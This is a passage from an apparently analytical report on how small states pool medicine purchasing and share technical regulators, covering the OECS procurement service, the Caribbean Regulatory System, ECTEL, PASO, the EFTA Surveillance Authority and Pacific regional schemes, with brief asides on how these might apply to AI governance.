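The OECS describes a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

1. A committee with a senior doctor and a purchasing officer from each health ministry reviews the common medicine list every year. The joint tender covers products on the list that are expensive or that members use in large, steady amounts.
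2. Each ministry forecasts how much it will need. The service has trained ministry staff and given them stock-keeping software, since a bad forecast leads to shortages, expired stock or costly emergency orders.
3. The service screens suppliers for quality, technical competence and financial health. Only those that pass can bid.
4. A smaller committee, with one purchasing officer per member, compares the bids and awards the contracts. The service then agrees terms with the winners for 18 months.
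5. Suppliers ship directly to each member. Three laboratories regularly test priority drugs, and the service has singled out 13, including the blood thinner warfarin, that the body may absorb differently from one version to another.
6. The service tells the ECCB to pay the supplier 60 days after the goods reach port. The ECCB pays in foreign currency from the member's own account and charges nothing for this, and the member then refills the account.

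A committee drawn from nine governments awards the contracts, which makes it harder for a drug company's sales staff to win over the decision-makers. Health ministers sit on a separate policy board with the heads of the OECS and the service and a representative of the ECCB. The board sets the service's direction but doesn't choose the suppliers.

The service adds a fee to members' purchases. *Does structural form matter?* (Parmaksiz, van de Bovenkamp and Bal, 2023), which compares four joint-buying schemes, reports that the service cut this fee in steps from 15% in 1986 to 9% since 2016. Purchases grew from EC$2 million a year to nearly EC$30 million over the service's first 40 years, so annual fee income has risen from about EC$0.3 million to EC$2.7 million despite the lower rate.

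Fees can fund a purchasing scheme only if orders keep coming. The Asthma Drug Facility, another scheme in the comparison, also planned to fund itself through a mark-up. It received too few orders, and its host organisation had to cover its costs until closing the facility in 2013.

### How much does the service save?

Published estimates differ widely. The highest in the table below comes from *TRIPS, the Doha Declaration and increasing access to medicines* (2005), an article on Ghana's medicine policy. *Pharmaceutical Procurement Service*, an account by the United Nations Office for South-South Cooperation (UNOSSC), is the most specific about what it compared. A 2017 OECS news release gives a total in dollars but doesn't specify which dollar. *Financing the transition* (2026), a paper on paying for disease control as foreign aid shrinks, cites reviews of several schemes, including this one.

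| Source | Period | Medicines covered | Saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TRIPS, the Doha Declaration and increasing access to medicines* | Before 2005 | Not stated | 44% of spending, on average | Not stated |
| UNOSSC | About 2016 | 20 essential medicines | 20% | What a country would pay alone |
| OECS | 2016/17 | All purchases, about $25 million | $5 million | Not stated |
| The Voice | 2026 | About 1,100 products, nearly EC$30 million | EC$5 million | Not stated |
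| *Financing the transition* | Several years | Products bought by several schemes | About 15%, on average | Buying individually |

The dollar figures for savings look more like a rule of thumb than a yearly measurement. EC$5 million is exactly a fifth of the EC$25 million that the service spent in 2016/17, and the OECS still reported the same saving in 2026, when purchases were higher. In June 2017, the OECS (2017) put the yearly saving at US$4 million (EC$10.8 million), about twice as much.

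The fee also reduces what a country saves. Suppose a medicine costs US$100 when a country buys alone and US$80 through the pool, before the fee. With a 9% fee, the country pays US$87.20 and saves about 13%. At the original 15%, it would have saved 8%. UNOSSC doesn't say whether its 20% figure accounts for the fee.

A harder problem is that nobody can observe what the members would pay today if they bought alone. Prices from before 1986 are a poor guide because generic medicines have changed a great deal since. A basket of 20 essential medicines may also overstate the service's savings, if these are the high-volume products for which pooled buying lowers prices most. Comparing members' prices with their neighbours' doesn't solve this. Preston, King and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmaceutical procurement among public sector procurers in CARICOM*, studied the price lists of four Caribbean public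 buyers and found that they did not report prices in a standard way; two of the lists, for example, included freight and insurance.

Better evidence that pooling lowers prices comes from outside the region. UMass Amherst's *Pooled Buying Can Reduce Costs of Life-Saving Drugs, But Planning is Key* describes an analysis of more than 39,000 purchases in 106 countries between 2007 and 2017, which found that pooling cut costs by up to 20%, though with trade-offs. International pools help most when the buyer is small and few firms make the drug, so they suit the Eastern Caribbean well. But a country can sometimes get low prices without a pool. Parmaksiz and colleagues note that Vanuatu and Solomon Islands were already paying less than the OECS members when Pacific governments considered a joint scheme that they never launched.

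Price comparisons also leave out quality. A country buying alone might find a cheaper tablet that nobody has tested. Some Caribbean countries have no medicines regulator, and Preston and colleagues point out that the public buyer may be the only body that checks a product before patients receive it.

### Buying outside the contract

A member can gain by leaving the pool for a single product, at the expense of the others. Suppose the members together buy one million tablets of a blood-pressure drug at US$0.80 each, and a rival supplier offers US$0.75 to a member that takes 40% of them. By accepting, that member saves US$20,000. At the next tender the pool can promise only 600,000 tablets, and the best bid rises to US$0.90. The remaining members now pay US$60,000 more than before. The rival can also raise its price later, once the pool is too weak to matter. (All these figures are invented.)

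The members address this with an exclusivity rule. While a contract runs, they must buy the products it covers only through the service, an arrangement UNOSSC calls a "buyers cartel". They can still buy anything the service does not offer. The rule also benefits suppliers, because the winner of a tender can expect the whole region's public orders. Parmaksiz and colleagues count this enforced participation among the reasons suppliers serve such a small market.

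Members have not always kept to the rule against buying outside the pool. Burnett (2015), in *Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States (OECS) Pharmaceutical Procurement Service (PPS)*, a presentation he gave as head of the service, listed "purchasing outside the cartel" among its problems, along with opposition and influence by suppliers. The OECS reported that at a board meeting in October 2023 his successor, Roselyn Opel, was still urging members to commit to the founding ideals of joint buying. Outside purchases mostly hurt the members that stay in the pool, which receive weaker bids at the next tender. They also hurt the supplier immediately, because it sells less than it expected.

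### What late payment does to the fund

Late payment was first on Burnett's list. In August 2017 he told a seminar in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines that the country was one of the worst defaulters in the OECS. According to WE FM (2017), the health minister, Luke Browne, replied in parliament that the country had settled every invoice up to the end of June. It had paid $3.43 million (presumably EC dollars) in six months, more than in the whole of 2016.

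Both men may have been right, since a country can pay late and still catch up. Browne said it was more convenient to pay invoices from the later months of the year in one lump sum near the end of the year. He also asked the government's medical stores to process delivery paperwork and clear goods through customs more quickly. So some of the delay came from ordinary administration, which a penalty would not necessarily fix.

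An invented example shows how much damage one slow payer can do. A fund buys US$1 million of medicine a month for its members and pays the suppliers before the members pay it back. The cash it needs is

monthly purchases × average delay in months,

with each member's delay weighted by its share of purchases. If everyone pays after two months, the fund needs US$2 million. If a member with 40% of purchases takes eight months, the average delay is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 months, and the fund needs US$4.4 million.

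| Who pays after eight months instead of two | Cash needed (US$ million) |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.0 |
| A member with 10% of purchases | 2.6 |
| A member with 40% of purchases | 4.4 |
| Everyone | 8.0 |

Someone has to supply the extra US$2.4 million. If the fund borrows it at 6%, it pays US$144,000 a year in interest. Raising everyone's fee to recover this would make the members who pay on time pay US$86,400 of it, while charging only the late payer would add 3% to that member's bills. If the fund cannot borrow, it has to pay its suppliers an average of 2.4 months later, and they will probably raise their next bids to allow for the delay. *Financing the transition* warns that prices can rise when less creditworthy countries join a pool. The same calculations would apply to governments that bought computing power together.

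The OECS members prepared for late payment when they set up the service, by each putting a third of its yearly medicine budget into its own account at the ECCB. In the example, a third of the US$12 million yearly budget is US$4 million, enough to cover an average delay of four months. That is twice what the fund needs when every member pays on time, but US$0.4 million less than it needs when the largest member takes eight months to pay.

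Separate accounts protect members that pay on time better than a common pot would. In the example, the slow member has deposited US$1.6 million but needs US$3.2 million to cover its own delay, while the others have deposited US$2.4 million and need only US$1.2 million. If the bank never uses one country's balance to pay another's suppliers, the slow member runs out of money first and the others keep receiving their medicines. In a common pot, the slow member's unpaid bills would take up US$3.2 million of the US$4 million, leaving too little for the others.

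The accounts do not force anyone to refill them on time, and the final sanction, stopping deliveries, would hurt patients who did not cause the delay. Burnett's public complaint was milder pressure, and it at least made a minister explain himself in parliament.

### Members that need different things

The OECS service signs contracts for all its members, which is the most integrated form of joint buying. *West Africa Reproductive Health Commodity Security*, a review of such schemes, also describes looser forms, down to just sharing price information. Parmaksiz and colleagues think the OECS was able to contract centrally because its members are similar in size, population and wealth, and so need similar medicines.

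The wider Caribbean would be much harder to serve. Of the four buyers that Preston and colleagues studied, one bought 468 different medicines and another 2,607. The buyer with the shortest list bought about 25% of the cancer and immune-system medicines that the World Health Organization (WHO) considers essential, compared with 63% and 69% for two buyers in richer countries. Its most expensive product cost US$127 a unit, while the most expensive products bought by the other two cost more than US$1,900 and nearly US$1,800. A joint tender for costly cancer drugs would do little for a country that cannot afford them at any likely price.

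The OECS members handle their differing needs mainly by limiting the joint tender to products that most of them use heavily. A member with an unusual need buys the product alone, usually in small amounts and without the pool's bargaining power. Browne complained about this in 2017 and wanted the service to cover more items. The service has since grown from 840 products to about 1,100, but each less common product adds work and brings in fewer orders.

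Laboratory supplies are harder to share than tablets, because the chemicals and spare parts must fit each laboratory's machines. Vincent Wheatley, a minister in the British Virgin Islands, said in 2023 that common equipment would let members lend one another supplies, but he called standardising it "a mammoth task".

Members also pay the same fixed price during a contract, whatever their size. This favours the smallest members, since a supplier has to process and ship a separate order for Montserrat's few thousand people. Burnett listed small countries' purchase orders as another of the service's problems.

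It is unclear how unequal the members' purchases are today. Pointville's *MBS spends $40 million annually on medications for NCD's, overseas medical care* (2025) reports that Antigua and Barbuda's health minister said in December 2025 that the country's Medical Benefits Scheme spent over $25 million a year through the service and met all its obligations. If those are EC dollars and the service's total is nearly EC$30 million, the other eight members together would account for only about EC$5 million. Yet Saint Vincent alone had bills of about EC$4.4 million for the first seven months of 2017. The Antiguan figure probably includes medicines bought elsewhere, or the total leaves something out. Antigua and Barbuda's true share matters because a late payment by a member with 80% of purchases could empty the fund.

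### One price for rich and poor

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, runs a much larger scheme for vaccines. Its Revolving Fund, which PAHO (2026) dates to the late 1970s, pays manufacturers from shared capital and gives members 60 days after delivery to repay it. A fee on each order adds to that capital. Members that pay late therefore tie up money that others could use, as with the common pot in the example.

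The fund charges every member the same price for a vaccine, regardless of income. It also asks manufacturers not to sell the vaccine more cheaply to anyone else. These rules suit middle-income countries, which might otherwise pay far more than the poorest ones. Manufacturers dislike the second rule because a discount for very poor countries in Africa would oblige them to offer the same discount across Latin America. Some might then refuse to offer the African discount, so PAHO has made exceptions for certain newer vaccines.

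A single price can also hurt a pool's poorest members. If a manufacturer would charge a rich country US$20 a dose and a poor one US$8, a common price of US$12 lowers the rich country's price by US$8 and raises the poor country's by US$4. The poor country gains only if the pool bargains the price below US$8. The OECS members have less reason to argue about this, since their incomes are closer together and most of their medicines are cheap generics.

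PAHO's members decide each year which vaccines to order through the fund, and they may buy others directly. A large country can therefore stay out of a purchase without breaking any rule. If the fund then orders too little to get a good price, the smaller countries pay more.

This risk is greater for the African island states, which began planning a joint scheme in September 2017. The group consists of Cabo Verde, Comoros, Guinea-Bissau, Madagascar, Mauritius, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Seychelles. Their health ministers met in Seychelles to discuss the high cost of medicines and committed to buying them together (WHO, 2024). By December 2025 the scheme had sent a first consignment to Seychelles and won a United Nations award (Seychelles Nation, *African island states win UN award for medicines access*, 2025).

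Madagascar has about 28 million people, and the other six countries have roughly five million combined. Its share of spending is presumably smaller than its share of the population, because Mauritius and Seychelles are much richer. Even so, if Madagascar dropped out of a tender after suppliers had bid, the suppliers might withdraw their offers or charge the other countries more. A binding minimum order would make Madagascar bear that cost itself, but might also make its government reluctant to join the tender.

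## How do shared technical regulators work when members' skills differ?

Most small states don't employ enough specialists to judge whether a medicine is safe, and they also lack aircraft inspectors and telecoms economists. Some therefore share technical regulators, whose inspections and expert assessments are probably the closest older parallel to testing AI models.

A shared regulator can decide for every member, or it can advise and leave each government to act, which helps only if someone in that government can use the advice. The five bodies below divide the work in different ways:

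| Body | Who does the technical work | Who takes the legal decision | Who pays | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL) | A regional directorate | National authorities | Telecoms companies, through fees | Members take years to pass common laws |
| Caribbean Regulatory System (CRS) | A very small regional staff, relying on larger regulators | Each government | Mainly donors | Few governments act on its recommendations |
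| Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) | Inspectors sent by the office | Each government | Members and donors | Weak early management and finances |
| EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA) | National authorities, ESA's staff and some EU agencies | ESA's three-member college, on compliance | The three member governments | Members adopt rules late |
| Planned Australia–New Zealand medicines agency | A joint staff | The agency's managing director | Industry, through fees | It never opened |

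### Common telecoms rules, one parliament at a time

Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines founded ECTEL by treaty in May 2000. The World Bank's *Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL)* describes three parts: a council of ministers, a regional directorate and a national commission in each state. The directorate drafts common policies and rules, and the national commissions handle licensing and supervise telecommunications companies. Hector Fontenelle (2024), ECTEL's director of economics and finance, calls the directorate an advisory body to the commissions. The commission in Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people, can therefore draw on the same specialists as the commissions in larger member states.

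ECTEL's directorate cannot bring a common rule into force, because each state has to write it into national law. ECTEL consulted twice on rules for the quality of phone and internet service before adopting them in 2007. Four members had put them into national law by 2009, according to the Digital Regulation Platform's *The ECTEL experience of quality of service regulation*.

A full replacement for the telecoms laws of 2000 took much longer. ECTEL said in 2009 that the laws needed revising, and it finalised a common bill in 2019, according to Our Today's *New telecommunications act for St Vincent and the Grenadines*. In 2016, the Saint Kitts and Nevis government information service announced that all five members would introduce the bill "in the near future" (SKNIS, *ECTEL Member States to Introduce New Electronic Communications Bill*). The bill extends regulation from telecommunications to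 electronic communications more broadly, and covers changes in company ownership and equal treatment of internet traffic.

| Member | Quality-of-service rules in national law | Common bill passed |
|---|---|---|
| Saint Lucia | 2007 | Not listed |
| Dominica | 2008 | Not listed |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 2008 | 18 February 2021 |
| Grenada | 2009 | Not listed |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | Not listed | 24 October 2022 |

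The dates for the bill come from Digital Watch's *Electronic Communications Bill*, an undated summary, so other members may have passed it since.

Agreeing the text of the bill took ten of the 12 years before the first vote, so slow parliaments account for only part of the delay. Saint Vincent was the second state to pass the bill, although it is missing from the list of states that adopted the quality rules, so the same weak member was not always last. Politics and crowded parliamentary timetables probably matter as much as skill. Companies working across the region have to follow old laws in some countries and new ones in others, which makes a common regulator less useful.

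### How the Caribbean reviews medicines approved elsewhere

The CRS is a unit of the Caribbean Public Health Agency (CARPHA) in Port of Spain. It began work in 2016 and serves CARICOM's 15 members, which have about 17 million people. It works by reliance on larger regulators. Liberti, Extavour and colleagues (2020), in *An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process for medicines*, describe the process:

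1. A manufacturer or importer applies. One of ten reference authorities must already have approved the medicine. They include the US, European and Canadian regulators, six in Latin America and the WHO's prequalification programme.
2. The staff check that the product is identical to the approved one, including its formula, packaging and factory.
3. They review selected evidence, such as factory certificates, summaries of trials, and data on how well the medicine keeps in a hot, humid climate.
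4. If the review is favourable, CARPHA issues a certificate recommending the medicine to its members.
5. Each government is expected to accept or reject the recommendation within 60 days.

The CRS started with one full-time technical officer and one or two part-timers. By June 2025 it had a programme manager, a technical officer and an administrative assistant, according to The Voice's *CARPHA strengthens medicine and vaccine oversight across the Caribbean* (2025). A staff this small could not assess new drugs from scratch, but it can check that a product matches one a larger agency has studied.

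With a staff this small, a single resignation matters. The full-time officer's post fell vacant in December 2017, and a part-timer covered the work until a replacement started in March 2018. Review times rose sharply that year:

| Median time in days | 2017 (10 products) | 2018 (11 products) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the review to start | 14.5 | 48 |
| Scientific assessment | 37 | 66 |
| Whole process | 57.5 | 148 |

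The vacancy was one cause of the delays. The CRS also received more products that other regulators had approved without WHO prequalification, and these needed new checks. By the second half of 2018, waiting and assessment times had returned to 2017 levels. Extavour worked for the CRS, so this is partly a self-assessment, but the figures are unflattering.

If a government used its full 60 days, the typical medicine would have taken about 118 days from application to national decision in 2017 and 208 days in 2018. The 2018 figure is longer than the 120 days that Guyana's own regulator aims for, though the regulator finds that target hard to meet when it is busy.

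A Gates Foundation grant paid for the unit at first. In November 2019, the CRS began charging manufacturers US$300 per application and local importers US$150. It had recommended 353 products by June 2025, or roughly 44 a year. At that pace, even if every applicant paid the higher fee, successful applications would bring in about US$13,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for one pharmacist. In DIA Global Forum's *Healthy People, Healthy Spaces, Healthy Caribbean* (2023), Extavour, by then the programme manager, said the Gates Foundation and PAHO still funded the unit.

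### When nobody acts on the advice

Governments have used the recommendations very unevenly. In 2021, Preston and colleagues found that few governments had bought any of the more than 100 products recommended by then. A 2023 review, *Comparison of the Latin America Regulation Landscape and International Reference Health Authorities*, listed only Guyana and Trinidad and Tobago as having adopted reliance on the CRS. By June 2025 Guyana had registered 164 recommended products, or 46% of the total. The Voice also gave figures for Haiti, which had registered five, and the Bahamas, which had registered two.

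These counts measure slightly different things, since a country can import a medicine without formally registering it. The Bahamas' chief pharmacist called the CRS "extremely important" in choosing COVID-19 vaccines from many possible donors and suppliers, help that a count of two registrations doesn't reflect. Still, most members seem to make little formal use of the recommendations.

National law is part of the reason. According to a PAHO analysis cited by Liberti and colleagues, only 55% of countries in the non-Latin Caribbean legally required medicines to have marketing authorisation. In the rest, a company has little reason to seek a recommendation for an approval it doesn't need. Guyana already had a department that registered medicines, and used the CRS to relieve that department when its workload was high. Advice is most useful to members with a working regulator, so it can widen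 the gap between them and the others.

A country that relies on foreign approvals can also keep selling a drug after the evidence for it has weakened, a problem that more staff in Port of Spain would not entirely fix. When a large regulator approves a promising drug early, it usually requires further studies to confirm that the drug works. *The therapeutic futility paradox*, a study of cancer-drug lawsuits in Ecuador, found that the country automatically registers drugs approved by major foreign agencies, without distinguishing early approvals or reproducing the follow-up.

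The CRS guards against this to some extent. It reviews changes to a product after recommending it, and can suspend the recommendation if the company fails to report them. By mid-2025 it had shared 742 product safety reports with its members. In one case it put a national regulator in touch with a manufacturer, which confirmed that a COVID-19 medicine on sale was fake. But Extavour said the CRS depends on information from its members because it cannot investigate locally, and she would ideally have a safety officer in every state.

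The CRS also has trouble getting information from reference authorities. They did not share confidential files on the products they had approved, so CRS staff had to use public websites and whatever the companies supplied. Liberti and colleagues explain that large regulators are busy and gain little from confidentiality agreements with very small ones. AI developers could be similarly reluctant to give pre-release access to a body that serves a small market.

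PAHO's *Toolkit for the Establishment of a Medical Products Regulatory System* (2025), written for small states, is also based on reliance. At a workshop in March 2025, PAHO and CARPHA discussed the future of the CRS as a regional regulatory body. Binding regional decisions would help the members that do not act today, but each would first have to pass a law accepting those decisions.

### Inspectors on loan in the Pacific

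A faulty aircraft can crash long after its paperwork is approved, so aviation safety requires repeated inspections. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO), based in Vanuatu, sends inspectors to island states that have too few of their own, but each state's civil aviation authority keeps the legal power to certify airlines and airports. Scoop's *PASO AGM Reaffirms Strong Commitment To Pacific Regional Aviation Safety And Security* (2020) listed ten states that had signed PASO's treaty, and three associate members attended that year's annual meeting.

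The Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) was supposed to support itself by charging for its services, but its members bought too few of them and it ran into financial trouble. The Asian Development Bank's evaluation of its own project, *Establishment of the Pacific Aviation Safety Office Project (Pacific Region)*, found that early management was weak and that some members wanted better and more transparent finances. PASO's council had finance and technical committees that could have helped, but had not made full use of them.

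Later accounts are more positive. When the council's chair retired in 2020 after 15 years with PASO, the organisation credited him with strengthening its governance and finances (Scoop, *PASO AGM Recognises Retiring Chairperson's Outstanding Contribution To Pacific Aviation Safety*, 2020). A farewell tribute is weak evidence, but PASO was at least still operating in 2024, for which it reported 568 days of regulatory oversight covering the whole region (PASO, 2025).

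The ten treaty members share about 570 days of work, roughly what three full-time inspectors could do at 200 days each. That is an average of 57 days per country for airlines, airports, security and everything else. This may be enough for a country with one airline and a few airstrips, but it leaves little spare time if an inspection finds something serious.

PASO depended heavily on experienced staff from richer countries, and the ADB expected that replacing them with Pacific islanders would take many years. The ADB still thought PASO had an advantage over hiring another country's inspectorate, because PASO's staff also advise members on how to fix the problems they find. A 2026 roadmap from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, still lists legal reform, effective delegation and "a capable regional oversight organization" among the things to establish. More than two decades after PASO was founded,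 the region had apparently not settled how much authority to give its shared inspectors.

### Three countries, one enforcer

Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are not EU members, but they belong to the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement. They have to follow most single-market rules without accepting the European Commission as their supervisor. EFTA's *EEA Law Enforcement* (2025) describes the two-pillar structure that makes this possible, in which the Commission and the EU's Court of Justice oversee EU members, while the EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA) and the EFTA Court oversee these three countries.

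A college of three members, one from each country, leads ESA. Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, therefore has as many votes as Norway, with more than five million. The college decides by majority, so the other two members can outvote the one from a country under investigation. The governments fund ESA themselves, and Norway provides most of the money.

The EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA) checks whether the three states apply the common rules, but doesn't apply the rules for them. If a state falls behind, ESA can send it a formal warning called a reasoned opinion, and then take it to the EFTA Court. In 2026, for example, ESA sent Iceland a reasoned opinion for failing to adopt an EU rule on animal and food shipments at border posts.

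The share of EU directives that each state had failed to adopt on time rose between late 2023 and late 2024, according to the EEA Joint Committee (2025):

| State | December 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Norway | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Liechtenstein | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway had each adopted nearly all the required rules, though Iceland and Norway missed ESA's older target of leaving no more than 1% unadopted. Liechtenstein, the smallest of the three, had the best record, so a small administration can keep up with a large body of rules. A legal warning can speed up a slow government, but it doesn't fix a shortage of lawyers in a small ministry.

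In some technical fields, an EU agency does the analysis and ESA makes the legal decision. A Council of the EU text on extending the EU's green bond rules to the three states provides that ESA will adopt certain decisions "on the basis of drafts prepared by ESMA", the EU's financial markets regulator. This arrangement lets the three states avoid direct rule by an EU agency. But ESA's college would probably find it hard to reject a draft from a body with far more specialists, so it may have less influence than its legal power suggests.

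The EU AI Act did not yet apply in the three states on 17 June 2026, so ESA had no role in enforcing it. The Future of Life Institute reported that officials were still considering whether to add the Act to the EEA Agreement, and that the three countries attended meetings of the EU's AI Board as observers. In the EU, national authorities oversee most AI systems, but the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly. Negotiators could follow the green bond example, in which case the AI Office would draft decisions about model developers in the three states and ESA would adopt them.

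### Why New Zealand held back

Australia and New Zealand planned the most integrated of these bodies, a single agency to regulate medicines, medical devices and other health products in both countries. New Zealand is too large to count as a small state under the usual cutoff, but Australia has about five times as many people. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Agreement between the Government of Australia and the Government of New Zealand* (2003) gave the smaller partner strong formal rights:

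- The two health ministers formed a council, and every decision needed both to agree, apart from some board appointments (Articles 4 and 6).
- A managing director took the regulatory decisions. The board supervised finances and strategy but could not tell the director how to decide a case (Article 7).
- The auditors-general of both countries audited the agency together (Article 8).
- Either parliament could strike down a rule, which then lapsed in both countries (Article 9).
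- Either country could exempt a product from the scheme, but only for exceptional reasons such as public health or culture (Article 12).
- Fees had to cover the agency's full costs after the governments had provided the initial funding (Article 15).

New Zealand would have had a veto over the rules, but Article 20 of the treaty made the veto less valuable. If either side ended the treaty, normally with three years' notice, the agency would continue under Australian law. New Zealand would keep only the share it could negotiate or win in arbitration, and it would have to build a new regulator because it had given up its own. Australia could therefore threaten to leave much more credibly than New Zealand could.

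On 9 December 2003, the day before the signing, the New Zealand parliament's Health Committee recommended against joint regulation of complementary products, such as herbal remedies and supplements, in *Trans-Tasman agency to regulate therapeutic products* (2003). An assessment for the committee, *Evaluating a Transtasman Agency to Regulate Therapeutic Products* (2003), judged that the savings in compliance costs seemed substantial, but that only politicians could decide whether they were worth the loss of sovereignty.

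Nixon and Yeabsley, in *Australia New Zealand Therapeutic Products Authority*, give several reasons for the failure. Some small New Zealand firms that sold only at home could not have met the new standards. The prime ministers never issued a joint statement of what they wanted, and health officials had to negotiate questions that belonged to more powerful ministries. Above all, the New Zealand government had not built support at home, and its coalition could not find the votes to ratify the agreement. They also quote a remark about merging with Australia, "what would we call it? The answer would be Australia," which reflects a wider fear that New Zealand would be absorbed.

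New Zealand put its bill on hold in 2007 until it had enough support in parliament, as Mondaq's *ANZTPA abandoned for now* reported. The governments later revived the project, then ended it in November 2014 after reviewing its costs and benefits. New Zealand's health minister, Jonathan Coleman, said separate systems best served both countries' interests, according to Scoop's *Medicine regulation upgrade planned*.

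Australia and New Zealand do share a food standards body, even though New Zealand has much less power in it. Nixon and Yeabsley count one New Zealander among the 10 ministers on its council and three among the 12 members of its board. But the body only writes standards, and New Zealand can opt out of any it dislikes, as it did when Australia adopted country-of-origin labels for food. An easy opt-out from individual standards seems to have reassured New Zealand more than an equal vote in a body that would have replaced its own regulator.

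Staying out did not solve New Zealand's problem. Nixon and Yeabsley warned that its medicines regulator was finding it harder to attract scarce specialists. Parliament eventually passed a modern law for all therapeutic products, but a new government repealed it in early 2024 before it took full effect, as *Reform, repeal, replace* recounts. The government then proposed to amend the existing 1981 law.

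### How both arrangements can leave a member weak

When a central staff decides for everyone, a technically weak member gets competent decisions immediately but loses its main reason to employ specialists. After ten years it may have nobody who can question the central staff's work, represent the country in technical meetings or run a replacement if the arrangement ends. This is a prediction from the exit terms of the Australian and New Zealand agency, which never opened.

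Under the advisory model, a member keeps its own office and its right to refuse advice. But if that office has one overworked pharmacist, or no law to apply, it may not act on good advice. The CRS and ECTEL provide direct evidence of this kind of delay. A member in this position can go years without effective regulation while the regional body reports a growing number of recommendations.

One compromise would be to let a recommendation take effect unless a government objects within, say, 60 days. This would help governments that are merely slow. But a government with nobody to read the file would approve medicines by default, so the regional body would in practice decide for it.

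### What training and secondment have achieved

Training could reduce the problem under either arrangement. After recommending each COVID-19 vaccine, the CRS held a webinar to take national regulators through its safety, efficacy and storage data. Extavour hoped this would build their skills. She also said that most regulators learn on the job, so they take longer to become able to create new procedures themselves.

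PASO reported progress on its Pacific Island Inspectors Program in 2024. In July 2025, it was testing a workforce scheme with one member and planned to extend it gradually to the others. This is a modest start after about 20 years of regional inspection. The number of local inspectors who qualify and stay will be a more useful measure of progress.

The number of inspectors depends on how many stay as well as how many are trained. If a programme trains *t* inspectors a year and a share *q* of all trained inspectors leaves each year, the number in post eventually settles at *t*/*q*. In a hypothetical example, ten countries together train four inspectors a year. If 20% leave annually, the countries end up with 20 inspectors, or two each. If 40% leave, perhaps for better-paid jobs with foreign airlines, they end up with ten, or one each, and a single resignation leaves a country with none. Halving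 the departure rate therefore does as much good as doubling the number trained, and may be cheaper.

Secondment, in which a government lends an official to the shared body but remains the employer, should teach more than a webinar because the official works on real cases. Evidence from these five bodies that secondment has closed skill gaps between members is hard to find. PASO mostly sends experts from the centre to the members instead, which fills a vacancy at once but teaches local staff only if they work alongside the visitor. Secondment is also hardest for small offices. An authority that lends one of its three inspectors for two years loses a third of its capacity, so the members with the most to learn may be the least able to take part unless someone pays for a replacement.

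## How often has pooling worked in the Pacific?

Several of the shared bodies described so far have lasted for decades, but survivors are a poor guide to how often pooling works. The best attempt at a success rate comes from the Pacific. In 2013, Dornan and Newton Cain assessed every scheme they could find in which island governments had tried to provide a service together. They counted 20 and judged that 11 had achieved some success. The revised journal version, *Regional Service Delivery among Pacific Island Countries* (2014), presents this as the first comprehensive study of the subject.

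### How the study worked

Pacific leaders had made pooling a priority in their 2005 regional strategy, the Pacific Plan, but nobody had since published an assessment of how the schemes had done. Dornan and Newton Cain counted a scheme only if it aimed to provide a regional service in place of national or local ones. They separately listed 11 programmes that mainly trained officials or shared information, such as an association of power utilities. They admit in their slides, *Do many hands make light work?*, that they "fretted a lot" about where to draw the line.

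For evidence they used annual reports, evaluations and interviews with people who had designed, run or assessed the schemes. They asked four questions about each one:

- Did it ever start?
- Did it last?
- Did it fill a gap in what national or local governments provided?
- Did it deliver anything besides training for national governments?

They then gave an overall verdict, which they call subjective. These are the 2013 verdicts, grouped by type of service:

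| Service | Scheme | Members | Verdict | Yearly budget (A$ million) | Significant donor funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | University of the South Pacific | 12 | Success | 82 | Yes |
| Education | School examinations board | 11 | Success | Not known | Yes |
| Fisheries | Forum Fisheries Agency | 17 | Success | 18 | Yes |
| Fisheries | Parties to the Nauru Agreement | 8 | Success | Under 1 | No |
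| Auditing | Regional Audit Initiative | 20 | Success, partly mixed | 1.8 | Yes |
| Trade | Export promotion offices | 14 | Success | 3 | Yes |
| Trade | Chief Trade Adviser | 13 | Success | 1.4 | Yes |
| Tourism | South Pacific Tourism Organisation | 15 | Success | 0.6 | No |
| Security | Assistance mission to Solomon Islands | 15 | Success | 1,000 over six years | Yes |
| Business | Private sector lobby group | 14 | Failure | 2.6 | Yes |
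| Insurance | Disaster insurance pilot | 5 | Too new to judge | 1.5 | Yes |
| Bulk buying | Medicines through Fiji | 3 | Success | Under 0.5 | Yes |
| Bulk buying | Vaccines through UNICEF | 13 | Mixed | Not known | No |
| Bulk buying | Joint medicine buying | 14 | Never launched | Under 0.5 | Yes |
| Bulk buying | Joint fuel buying | 5 | Never launched | Under 0.5 | Yes |
| Transport | Air Pacific | 7 at its peak | Failure | 360 | No |
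| Transport | Pacific Forum Line (shipping) | 12 at its peak | Failure | 32 | Yes |
| Transport | Pacific Aviation Safety Office | 8 | Failure | Not known | Yes, at the start |
| Transport | Micronesian shipping regulator | 3 | Success | Under 1 | No |
| Transport | Small islands' shipping scheme | 5 | Partly launched | Under 0.5 | Yes |

Only two of the nine schemes in bulk buying and transport succeeded, compared with nine out of ten in the other fields, excluding the insurance pilot. The budget for Air Pacific dates from after most of the governments had sold their shares in the airline.

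### Tuna and an airline

Tuna swim between countries' waters, so a government that lets in too many foreign boats reduces its neighbours' catch as well as its own, and each country has a reason to care how well the others manage their fisheries. The eight Parties to the Nauru Agreement, whose waters hold a large share of the world's tuna, limit the number of days that vessels may fish and divide those days among themselves. The wider Forum Fisheries Agency later adopted many of the smaller group's rules, and its technical staff helped put them into practice. The agency earns over a third of its income from registering foreign vessels and similar schemes.

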